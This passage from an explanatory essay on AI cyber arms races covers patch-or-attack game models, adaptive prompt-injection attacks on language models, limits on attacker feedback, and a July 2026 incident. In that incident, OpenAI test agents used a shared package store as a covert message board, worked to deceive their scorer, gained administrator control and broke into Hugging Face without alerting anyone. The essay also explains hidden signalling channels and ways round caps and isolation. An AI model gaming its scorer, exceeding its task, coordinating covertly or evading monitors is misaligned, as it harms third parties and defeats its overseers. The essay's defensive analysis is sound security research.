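*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017), co-written by Santa Barbara team founder Giovanni Vigna, presents a mathematical model of the choice between patching, attacking and waiting. Two players run software with the same flaw. In each round, a player who does not know of the flaw can only wait. A player who knows of it can attack, release a patch or stockpile the flaw for later, but once a patch is out, that player can only attack or do nothing.

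Neither player knows whether the other has found the flaw, so each keeps an estimate. Suppose a player puts the chance that the rival knows at *b*. The rival has a chance *p* of finding the flaw unaided in each round, and a chance *q* of detecting an attack and copying it. If the player attacks, the estimate for the next round becomes:

1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

With invented values of *b* = 0, *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5, one attack raises the estimate from 0 to 0.55. Without the attack it would have risen only to 0.1.

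To find an equilibrium, Bao and colleagues work backwards from the last round. If *s* describes the round, the two estimates and whether a patch is out, the value of *s* to one player is:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a*, min over *b′* of [*R*(*s*, *a*, *b′*) + expected *V*(next *s*)]

Here *a* is the player's choice, *b′* is the rival's and *R* is the immediate gain. The player picks the choice with the best total after the rival's most damaging reply. One player's gain is always the other's loss. The calculation also includes how fast each player can install a patch across all its machines and how long each needs to turn a rival's patch into an exploit.

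An earlier model, in which each player chose once between attacking and disclosing the flaw, had implied that at least one player should always attack. Bao and colleagues found a case in which both players did best by patching. One player gained 2 points a round from attacking and the other gained 20, and the player with more to gain could copy an attack 90% of the time. The player with less to gain had too much to lose from a copied exploit, and stockpiling was risky because the rival might find the flaw too.

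Restraint in this case depended on both the threat of a copied attack and quick repairs. Without copying, both players attacked until the end. If copying was still possible but one player was slower to patch, the other attacked. In another case, the best plan was to release a patch and then attack two rounds later, while the rival was still installing it.

The group then replayed the contest with a version of Mechanical Phish that followed their model. They estimated the rivals' abilities from the first 15 rounds and updated the penalty for each patch once its real effect was known. Mechanical Phish's score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, which would have moved the team from third place to second and earned it another $250,000.

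The model's strategy scored only about 1,500 points more than Team Shellphish calculated for never patching, so most of the gain may have come simply from patching less. This comparison is rough because the two replays used different methods. The replay also kept the rivals' moves fixed, although real rivals might have responded to the new strategy.

### Where the model would fail

Each player in the model knows how good the other is at finding flaws, copying attacks and installing patches. The contest came close to this because the rounds were short and a system could learn from dozens of them. States and criminal groups, however, hide their abilities and may hold back attacks to appear weak. Bao and colleagues leave such deception to later work.

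They also assume that a victim who detects an attack knows who sent it and can use the same attack in return. On a real network, attackers may go through someone else's computers, or may not run the software they are attacking. An exploit for a hospital's patient records system is little use against a criminal who doesn't run that system. The threat of a copied attack is then weak, so the model's main reason for restraint disappears.

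The assumption that one side gains whatever the other loses also leaves out damage that hurts both sides, such as an attack spreading to a shared supplier, and the benefit to everyone when somebody reports a flaw. The researchers acknowledge that a side might gain a good reputation by disclosing flaws. This matters for states, which also have to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it for later use.

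### A contest without attacks on rivals

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, also banned human help, but the systems found and repaired flaws without attacking each other. They worked on the source code of large, real software projects and could use language models within a fixed budget. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers judged them mainly on the flaws they discovered and the patches they produced.

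The systems still competed for prizes, but they had no rival's exploit to copy and no reason to hide a trap in a patch. The rules removed the arms race by removing what the systems could gain from harming each other, so there was no need to restrict what anyone observed.

In the final, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about and repaired 11 of them. The average cost per task was about $152.

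The two contests' results are not directly comparable, because finding a flaw in source code is easier than breaking a program that a rival is defending. But they make the quiet end of the 2016 final a poor guide to what newer systems would do under the same rules. Price and colleagues argue that waiting to be attacked before patching made sense because so few programs were broken. If rivals could break most programs, patching in advance might be better, and every patch would then give those rivals something to study.

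## Attackers that learn from a defender's replies: the value of limiting feedback

The machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge could download their rivals' patches, but an attacker on the internet usually sees only the replies to its own attempts. An adaptive attacker uses each reply to choose its next attempt, so a defender might weaken it by sending fewer replies or by putting less information in each one.

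### What fifteen attempts are worth

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much such an attacker gains, using 21 scenarios. In each scenario, the defender is a language model doing a routine job, such as assessing suppliers, drafting replies to customers or helping with code. A second model, the attacker, controls one piece of the text that the defender reads. The attacker wins if the defender's output breaks a rule fixed in advance, for example by revealing a previous user's password. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts and remembers all of them, along with the defender's replies. The defender remembers nothing from earlier attempts.

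Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in a total of 945 contests. The attackers won three contests on the first attempt and 108 by the fifteenth. Their success rate against each defender rose from 0–1% to between 7.9% (Opus) and 16.8% (Gemini), and was still rising when the attempts ran out. Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher final rates, 8.3–19.0%, in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML. The defenders had no real tools to misuse, so a win produced forbidden text but no actual damage.

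Even an attacker that learned nothing would win more often with more attempts, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three of the scenarios. Attackers that could see their history won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers with the same 15 attempts per contest but no history won none, despite having up to 540 attempts in total, which means repetition alone can't explain the gap.

The control still overstates what a defender could gain by hiding its replies, because it also removed the attackers' memory of their own attempts. An attacker that received no replies would still know what it had sent and could avoid repeating itself, so its success rate would probably lie between that of the control and that of attackers that saw the replies.

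The benefit also depended on the attacker. Opus won 11 of its 18 contests with a history, while GPT-5.4 won two of its 18. Opus may have been better at using the replies, or simply more willing to attack, since models sometimes refuse such tasks. If skill was the reason, feedback will help attackers more as models improve.

### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Such a test resembles the first round of these contests, in which almost every attack failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences with attackers that adapted to each one. Some were meant to stop prompt injections and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden.

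Some defences added instructions to the model's prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some put a separate filter on its input or output, and the rest ran a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. For each defence, the researchers picked the type of attacker they thought most likely to succeed. Most were programs that proposed an attack, received a score and revised the attack. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest.

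The adaptive attackers broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Attacks got past even the most resistant filter 71% of the time. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants between them succeeded every time.

These results show that a defence can look strong only because nobody has adapted to it, but they don't show how much limiting feedback would have helped. The programs that attacked the filters received each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service need not reveal, as well as its verdict. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. The human results are less encouraging for a defender that relies on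 revealing little, since the contestants succeeded even with limited information and feedback.

### How much a reply gives away

Suppose a bank's filter blocks any payment above a secret limit, which is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. A thief tries to send $513. If the payment goes through, the limit is between 513 and 1,024, and if it fails, the limit is between 1 and 512. Either way, 512 candidates remain. Each further test halves that number, so ten replies reveal the limit, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the bank allows only five tests, 32 candidates remain (1,024 ÷ 2⁵).

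The content of each reply matters more than the number of replies. The table compares three kinds of reply about a secret number from 1 to 1,024.

| What each reply reveals | Replies that always suffice to find the number | Candidates left after five replies |
|---|---|---|
| How far off the guess is, and in which direction | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the guess is too high | 10 | 32 |
| Only whether the guess is exactly right | 1,023 | 1,019, if all five guesses are wrong |

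Information theory measures these differences in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The secret number contains 10 bits of information. A reply that says whether the guess is too high can reveal a full bit. A reply that says only whether the guess is correct reveals about 0.01 bits on average after the first guess, because the attacker already expects that guess to be wrong.

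If a secret holds *H* bits and each reply reveals at most *I* bits, an attacker needs at least about *H* ÷ *I* replies to learn all of it. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for attacks on language models, including attacks that choose each question based on all the earlier answers. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives the example of a leak of 0.05 bits per reply. At that rate, a 10-bit secret would take at least 200 replies to learn.

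The bound holds however clever the attacker is, but a defender seldom knows how many bits its replies leak. An attacker may also profit without learning the whole secret. When 32 candidates remain, the thief can send a payment for the lowest amount, which is certain to go through and is at most $31 below the limit. A cap of five tests therefore keeps the exact limit secret but does almost nothing to protect the money. The same cap works well for a password, because a thief who has narrowed it down to 32 candidates still has to guess the right one to log in.

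### Caps, delays, refusals and linked accounts

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of attempts. Of the 108 successful attacks Jain and colleagues counted, 48 came within the first five attempts and 35 within the first three, so a cap of five would have prevented more than half. But an attacker limited to five attempts per account can get the original 15 back by opening three accounts. How well a cap works therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, which may be very hard at a bank that checks passports but takes almost no effort at a free email service.

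A cap does even less against an attacker that can settle for any target. With three attempts at each defender, the attackers in these contests won 3.7% of the time. At that rate, an attacker that tried 100 companies would, on average, break into three or four of them.

Delay slows down an attacker that has to wait for one reply before it can choose the next test. If the bank allows each account one test a day, a thief with one account needs ten days to find the limit. Extra accounts shorten the wait, but the number needed rises steeply. With *k* accounts, the thief can test *k* amounts on the same day and divide the candidates into *k* + 1 groups. A thief with three accounts needs five days, because 4⁵ = 1,024, and a thief with 31 accounts needs two, because 32² = 1,024. Finding the limit in a single day takes 1,023 accounts. Delay can be useful if the bank changes the limit every few days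 or if someone investigates odd payments in the meantime.

A defender can also refuse without giving a reason, but an attacker can still learn from the refusal. The thief only needs to know that a payment failed, so a vaguer error message doesn't make him use more accounts. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem in image-recognition systems. Some of these systems reject queries that look like part of an attack, and earlier researchers had built an attack that used the rejections to learn how to avoid them. Instead of refusing, the defender can give a misleading answer, which is known as misdirection.

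Vague refusals also hinder honest users, who can't correct a mistake if nobody explains it. Making the defender harder to fool may inconvenience them less. Jain and colleagues held an open competition in which every team used the same small model but could write its own software around it. Attackers beat the best team's defence 5.7% of the time and the worst team's 32.2% of the time, and the more secure defences were not noticeably less helpful with ordinary requests. The comparison is loose because the helpfulness tests used different tasks and may have used different versions of the software.

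Finally, a defender can link attempts together to detect a campaign whose individual events look harmless. If the bank freezes an account as soon as one of its payments fails the filter, the thief will lose five accounts on average over his ten tests, and at most ten. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that linking queries by account or internet address works only if attackers don't team up. A later defence, Blacklight, compares the queries themselves, whoever sent them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained an attack that also evaded Blacklight by varying its queries enough to look unrelated, and the attack could do this without observing any rejections.

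A defender that remembers earlier attempts can link them in a simple way. When Jain and colleagues gave their defenders this memory and left the attackers' instructions unchanged, the attackers' wins fell from 31 of 54 contests to 17. Attackers whose instructions took the memory into account won eight. However, almost all of the drop from 31 to 17 came from one scenario, in which the defender drew up a list of tasks from a meeting. Wins there fell from 13 of 18 to one, while results in the other two scenarios hardly changed. An attacker can also get around this memory by opening a new account for each attempt, unless the defender can link the accounts.

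### Practising on a copy

All of these limits depend on the attacker having to practise on its target. An attacker with a copy of the same model can practise on the copy as often as it likes and approach the real target only when it has an attack that works. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights, and many companies build their products on the same few commercial models.

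To see how well this would work, Jain and colleagues saved the messages from 62 successful attacks and replayed them against all three models, three times each. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model the attacker had developed them on, and in 11.8% of trials against the other two. Each replay included the attack's early failed messages, in their original order, so a tight cap might still have stopped some of the attacks.

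The average of 11.8% hides large differences between pairs of models. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, slightly more often than they worked on GPT-5.4 itself, whereas attacks developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only six of 114. So a company that runs a different model from everyone else, or keeps its choice of model secret, may gain a lot of protection or none, depending on which model it runs and which one the attacker practised on.

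### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak when employees change jobs or when enemies capture or buy the equipment. The owner can replace a key in minutes but may need years to replace a design. Security engineers now apply the principle well beyond ciphers, and criticise systems that break it as "security through obscurity".

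Nasr et al. and Tsingenopoulos et al. both accept the principle, and one of the twelve defences illustrates it. The defence ran a hidden check on the model's behaviour. Keeping the check secret helped, but not enough to make the defence effective. Automated attacks designed without knowledge of the check still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for attacks designed with full knowledge of it.

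Defenders can limit feedback without hiding a system's design, so the limit does not break Kerckhoffs's principle. A bank tells its customers that three wrong PINs will lock a card, and the rule works just as well when thieves know it. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so a thief has a 0.03% chance of guessing it in three tries but would be certain to find it with unlimited tries. The PIN is the key here, and it would be useless without the limit on feedback.

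Tsingenopoulos and colleagues add another argument for limits of this kind. A deployed model can't retrain itself during an attack, so something else has to respond. They conclude that systems which control what an attacker gets back are a necessary addition to a robust model, but that such systems are not enough, because an attacker that adapts will eventually get round any fixed version of them.

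The comparison with a PIN is weakest in that each card has its own PIN, which its owner can change, while every copy of a language model has the same weak points, and removing them can take another round of training. What an attacker learns about a model therefore stays useful for longer and against more targets, unless the defender also varies its defence between attempts.

A defender can follow the principle during testing and limit feedback after deployment. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers the details of every defence in the system. If those testers fail, the defender has some reason to trust the design, and the limits then make an attack slower and more expensive. If the testers succeed within an hour, the limits are the only obstacle to an attacker doing the same.

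### When both sides retrain

So far, only the attacker has learned. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) let both sides learn in a simulated computer network at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They first trained an attacking agent with no defender present, then trained a defending agent against it. They retrained the attacker against the new defender and kept alternating between the two. After each opponent's update, retraining alone was enough for an agent to recover lost performance.

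The experiment shows that such a race can keep going, but it was an early test and the researchers illustrate it with a single graph. Each agent also had unlimited practice against the opponent's latest version, which real rivals try to prevent. An attacker without that access would have to learn from whatever the live defence revealed, and limiting that feedback would slow its retraining.

The same limits could hurt the defender, which needs to see attacks in order to train against them. Nasr and colleagues found that training a model on a fixed collection of attacks gave it little protection against new ones. In image recognition, the training that produced real robustness used attacks that kept improving throughout. OpenAI's joint training of attackers and defenders applies that idea to language models. A defender that can run its own attacker gets this practice without revealing anything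 to a real opponent.

Oesch and colleagues doubt that defending agents could always be retrained in time if attacking agents learn to create new attacks within minutes or seconds. Many organisations can't afford to retrain a defence at all, so they would face attackers that had improved by fighting richer defenders.

### An arms-race ratio

Money spent on defence can attract more effort from the attacker. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this mathematically. An attacker and a defender each decide how much AI to deploy. The attacker's AI strengthens its attacks and also weakens the defender's AI, for example by learning to avoid detection. The more defence there is, the more the attacker gains by weakening it. Bono calls the defence's loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

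He compares the two sides with a ratio. It divides the increase in the risk of a breach from one more small unit of attacking AI by the reduction in that risk from one more small unit of defensive AI. Below 1, the defender's next unit has the larger effect, and above 1, the attacker's does. Before either side has deployed any AI, the ratio is:

*R*₀ = α*N*^ρ ÷ [δ₀*s*(1 + γ(*N* − 1))]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
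|---|---|---|
| α | How much the first unit of attacking AI strengthens an attack | 1 |
| *N* | Number of attack surfaces, meaning separate ways in, such as email, laptops and cloud storage | 10 |
| ρ | How thinly the defender's capacity to process warnings spreads as surfaces are added, from 0 (no thinning) to 1 (an equal split) | 1 |
| δ₀ | How effective defensive AI is before the attacker adapts to it | 0.5 |
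| *s* | How broad a range of warning signs the defender collects | 4 |
| γ | How much a warning on one surface helps detection on the others, from 0 to 1 | 0, then 1 |

The values in the table are invented. If the defender treats each surface separately, γ is 0 and the ratio is 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so the attacker's first unit does five times as much as the defender's. If a warning on one surface counts fully on all the others, γ is 1 and the ratio is 10 ÷ (2 × 10) = 0.5. The defender has the advantage once γ exceeds about 0.44. Adding another ten surfaces would double the first ratio to 10 but leave the second at 0.5.

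The defender's advantage shrinks as it invests. If γ is 1 and the defender has deployed *d* units of AI while the attacker has deployed none, Bono's general formula reduces to *R*₀ + (α + β)*d*, where β is the rate at which the attacker's first unit would wear down the defence. If β is 0.5, a single unit of defence raises the ratio from 0.5 to 2. The defender is safer, but the attacker's next unit now has twice the effect of the defender's next unit.

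Bono's model has no variable for what the attacker can observe. Limiting feedback would presumably lower β by making a defence harder to wear down. Even if β fell to zero, the ratio in this example would still rise to 1.5, because the attacker's AI also strengthens attacks in ways that don't depend on studying the defence. Linking accounts instead resembles an increase in γ, since the defender learns from one attempt how to recognise the next.

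For a single attack surface, Bono shows that if there is only one equilibrium and both sides adjust gradually, their spending settles at the same level wherever it started. A race in this model therefore does not have to escalate without limit the way the prices of the book about flies did. The level may be low, because the attacker can find AI unprofitable against a defence that is hard to wear down, or high, with both sides spending heavily to hold their positions. If the attacker can wear the defence down fast enough, there may be more than one equilibrium, and this result no longer applies.

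The model treats all attack surfaces as alike and takes γ as given, although linking systems costs money. Bono did not fit it to data from real attacks, so we can't use it to tell which side is ahead today. He also argues, outside the formal model, that companies will share too few warnings. A bank that reports an attack helps every other bank to recognise it but receives only a small part of the benefit. Meanwhile, an attacker with accounts at ten banks can combine everything it learns from them.

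### Defences that attackers cannot wear down

Defenders have to keep improving both their detection of attacks and their limits on feedback as attackers improve. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, compares detection with removing a dangerous ability altogether. In the paper's model, a defender has to restore detection each time the attacker improves, but a removed ability stays removed however capable the attacker becomes. An AI agent with no access to the payment system can't make a fraudulent payment, no matter how many replies an attacker has studied.

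Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and leave fitting the model to real data to later work. The remedy also sacrifices much of an agent's usefulness when the dangerous ability is the reason for having the agent. A bank can remove the ability to make payments from an agent that only answers questions about opening hours, but not from one that pays invoices.

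## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: when isolation between agents failed

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents came from one developer, had similar tasks and helped each other, so this was not a fight between AI systems. The case matters because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, and an observation firebreak between rivals needs the same kind of separation.

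### From a shared package store to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access. But they all installed software from the same internal package store, and they came into contact with each other through it.

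OpenAI traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent in an unrelated training run lacked a file and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the store, and on 4 July their traffic overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, closed the route to administrator control and restricted the requests agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents had found another way to leave messages.

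Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main board. The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Within an hour, another agent suggested how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. The agents wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would read their logs and reject a flag obtained this way, so hundreds worked on deceiving it.

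On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next day it got a Hugging Face server to reveal private files. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds more joined in. That afternoon agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of servers. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents a week later.

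### What the agents gained from seeing each other

An ExploitGym agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scorer at work. But an agent near the end of its budget could leave behind a small program that sent a message to the board when the scorer read the agent's files. The other agents learned something about the scorer from this, but the agent that had set it up gained nothing. Some agents ruined their own runs in experiments of this kind. If isolation had worked, the experiments would have been pointless, because no other agent could have read the results. Agents that pool what they learn can also get round a cap on attempts, much as an attacker with several accounts can.

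Wijk and colleagues caution that the coordination may have distracted the agents as well as helping them. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. They didn't need one because, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not switched on the check that the agents were trying to evade. The break-in is clearer evidence of the effect of sharing, since over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the break-in began soon took part.

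Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking a real company was outside their task, then continued. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). An operator therefore can't rely on the agents to report that a barrier between them has failed.

### What the investigators established and what they inferred

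The existence and scale of the board are well established. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of its contents and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The link to Hugging Face is also well established, because investigators at OpenAI and Hugging Face separately found the same stolen credentials and outside storage account.

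The agents' motive is less certain. Hugging Face concluded that the intruder wanted to steal the test solutions, in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their explanation is more convincing. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, but Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning. Many agents had already decided that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so there would have been little for them to steal.

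But the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of that reasoning for them, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the team had six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary, estimates that the same model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's attempt to add malicious code to a Hugging Face project under a harmless label without making clear that this was deceptive. Another time, it invented differences between two datasets. The team checked samples by hand but could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

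Errors like these affect the explanation of the agents' motives more than the count of their messages. The figure of 700 attackers falls between the two, because it depends on how taking part is defined.

OpenAI also chose the dates and agreed the questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so claims about those safeguards rely on OpenAI's own account.

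### Hugging Face's automated defences

Hugging Face used AI to defend itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted security alerts, and connections between those alerts exposed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused the work because the logs contained real attack code, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, whose published weights let the company run it on its own machines.

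These systems detected and analysed the attack. The disclosure doesn't say whether they changed any defence while it was under way, or whether the agents changed tactics in response to them. It therefore offers no evidence of an arms race between AI systems.

The agents did adapt to simpler obstacles. On 10 July, Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, and they looked for ways round the block. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access three days later. One agent took the resulting error for maintenance or an overloaded service and decided to wait, which suggests that an unexplained failure can confuse an attacker. Most of the other agents had already stopped running by then.

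Whether staff were available may have mattered as much as AI. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a daily count of the reconstructed actions, and 7,677 of them (about 44%) fell on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### Why blocking direct messages is not enough

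Two agents can communicate whenever one can change something that the other can read. The package store had no messaging function, but agents could create folders and write messages in the folder names. They also left text in the labels on stored items and in requests for web pages that didn't exist, since the store recorded the names of requested pages. Outside OpenAI, they exchanged files through a public storage service and datasets on Hugging Face.

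The agents began observing each other before any of them sent a message. The store showed each agent what the others had downloaded, which is how some of them discovered that other agents were there. This part of the incident is the most relevant to rivals, because an agent can learn from another's traces without the cooperation that a conversation requires.

Messages on the board also survived sandbox resets, which erased an agent's recent memory. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to regain administrator control. A barrier that separates only agents running at the same time would not have prevented this.

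Agents could still signal to each other even if they had nowhere to write text. Suppose one agent can download any combination of 20 packages and a second can see which ones it chose. Each package is a yes-or-no signal, so together they can carry 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different messages. If the store hides the list but delivers recently used packages faster, the second agent may be able to recover some of that information by timing its own downloads.

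Permitted messages can carry hidden ones too. An agent that files routine status reports could write "finished" for yes and "completed" for no. Ten such choices could encode any of 1,024 messages, and a person reading the report would notice nothing odd. The messages on the board were cryptic but not disguised in this way, so the incident doesn't show how likely agents are to do it.

Two sides normally have to agree on a hidden code before they can use it. Copies of one model may need less preparation, because they tend to produce the same ideas. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand terse messages immediately, and two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Rival systems from different developers might find it harder to communicate without agreeing on a code first.

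A barrier between agents therefore has to cover everything they share, including storage, activity logs and any website that both can reach. An operator could give each agent its own read-only copy of a fixed collection of packages, so that agents could not leave notes there or see each other's downloads. The copies would take up space, and an agent that needed a package outside the collection would have to stop until somebody added it.

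### Cutting connections after an anomaly

One defence in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, is to cut an agent's connections when its behaviour looks abnormal. This can stop a stolen password or a new attack method from spreading if it is done early enough and to enough agents.

Suppose a monitor correctly flags 90% of the 1,200 agents on the board and disconnects them. That leaves 120, more than twice the 53 agents that posted 1,188 messages in the board's first three hours. If the monitor also wrongly flags 1% of 20,000 agents that are doing their work properly, it disconnects 200 of them. The operator could instead shut down the shared service, which would cut off the remaining 120 but also all 20,000 agents that are working properly.

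OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to decide when to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test need not stop. ExploitGym is a test of hacking, which makes hacking by the agents look less alarming. An automatic rule would not have depended on the team's judgement, but it might also have interrupted many legitimate tests.

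Even after a full shutdown, agents can start leaving each other messages again. The rebuild of 5–6 July erased the old messages but didn't change what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the earlier board was in use, and its agents were leaving messages again less than three days after the rebuilt store came online.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. Agents could exchange about 400 messages in that hour at the rate of the board's first three hours. The method for calculating flags would probably have spread anyway, but the first leak of Hugging Face's files came more than two days later, so a pause on this schedule could have prevented the break-in.

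### Sandboxed markets and layered isolation

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, proposes containing whole populations of agents. Agents would deal with each other in virtual markets that are fully or partly sealed off from the outside world. The operators would set the rules for transactions, keep records that others could audit, track each agent's reputation and install circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges.

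A fully sealed market would keep harm inside, but its agents couldn't book a flight or buy anything from an outside supplier. A partly sealed market is more useful, but every opening needs protection. The paper proposes a design but reports no trial of it in practice. OpenAI's sandboxes were partly sealed in much the same sense, and the agents got out through the opening for software packages.

A circuit breaker also needs something to measure. The overload of 4 July worked like a crude one, since the store stopped when traffic exceeded its capacity, but it came more than seven weeks after the first note. A traffic limit would have missed the messages sent early on, when the board was easiest to close, because there were so few of them.

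In response, OpenAI is putting several barriers around each agent. It removed the package store from the system that runs its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which separate the code from the underlying computer, and puts two independent layers of network control around them. An agent that gets through one layer should still face the other. These restrictions make research slower or narrower, because some work needs web pages or new packages. High-risk agents may use only saved web content, and only where their work requires it.

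Most of these network controls restrict access to the internet, but agents can use a message board inside a shared service without internet access. OpenAI's plans to isolate or replace shared services address this more directly, as does its plan to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate an incident.

The evidence for OpenAI's measures comes mainly from tests it ran after the attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents running with the instructions and software that customers get attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often in some tests. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for, and a new group of agents might use a channel that nobody has thought to monitor.

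Complete isolation would also prevent cooperation that OpenAI wants. Its models can finish a large job faster by dividing it among several agents, which exchange results through an official tool. An operator could keep that tool, record everything sent through it and close every other channel it can find. But OpenAI believes that training with the official tool helped teach its agents to improvise their own channels. Training agents to cooperate may therefore make them harder to isolate.

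## Programs that read each other's code: the case for more observation

Keeping AI agents apart can stop them from sharing attacks, but it can also stop rivals from learning that they could safely hold back. Game theorists have studied the opposite arrangement, in which each side's program reads the other's code before either acts. In theory, this lets rivals cooperate where they would otherwise fight.

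### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two companies' AI agents meet once. Each chooses, at the same moment, either to cooperate by leaving the other's systems alone or to defect by attacking them. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists the first company's payoff first.

| | Second company cooperates | Second company defects |
|---|---|---|
| First company cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First company defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

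If the second company cooperates, the first gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each company therefore gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 2. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and because the companies meet only once, neither can punish the other later.

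This game, the prisoner's dilemma, is a simple model of an arms race.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game by having each player submit a program instead of an action. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text. One program he considered cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If the second company submits this program, the first has these options:

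| The first company submits | Result | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | The texts match and both cooperate | 2 |
| A program that always cooperates | The texts differ, so the second company defects | 0 |
| A program that always defects | The texts differ and both defect | 1 |
| A copy with an added line that makes it defect | The texts differ and both defect | 1 |

Any other program would also fail the comparison and earn at most 1. Neither company gains by switching programs, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. It needs no outside authority to punish a company that switches, because the other company's program already does so.

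A complete observation firebreak would destroy this equilibrium. A program that receives no information about its rival can't make its action depend on the rival's code, so both companies are back in the original game and both defect. A firebreak does no such harm in the two-server game, because the two sides have nothing to cooperate on.

Exact matching is fragile, however, because an extra comment in one company's copy makes the two programs defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to draw up the list in advance. Since rival companies are unlikely to run identical software, later researchers looked for programs that judge a rival by what it will do.

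### Cooperating on proof

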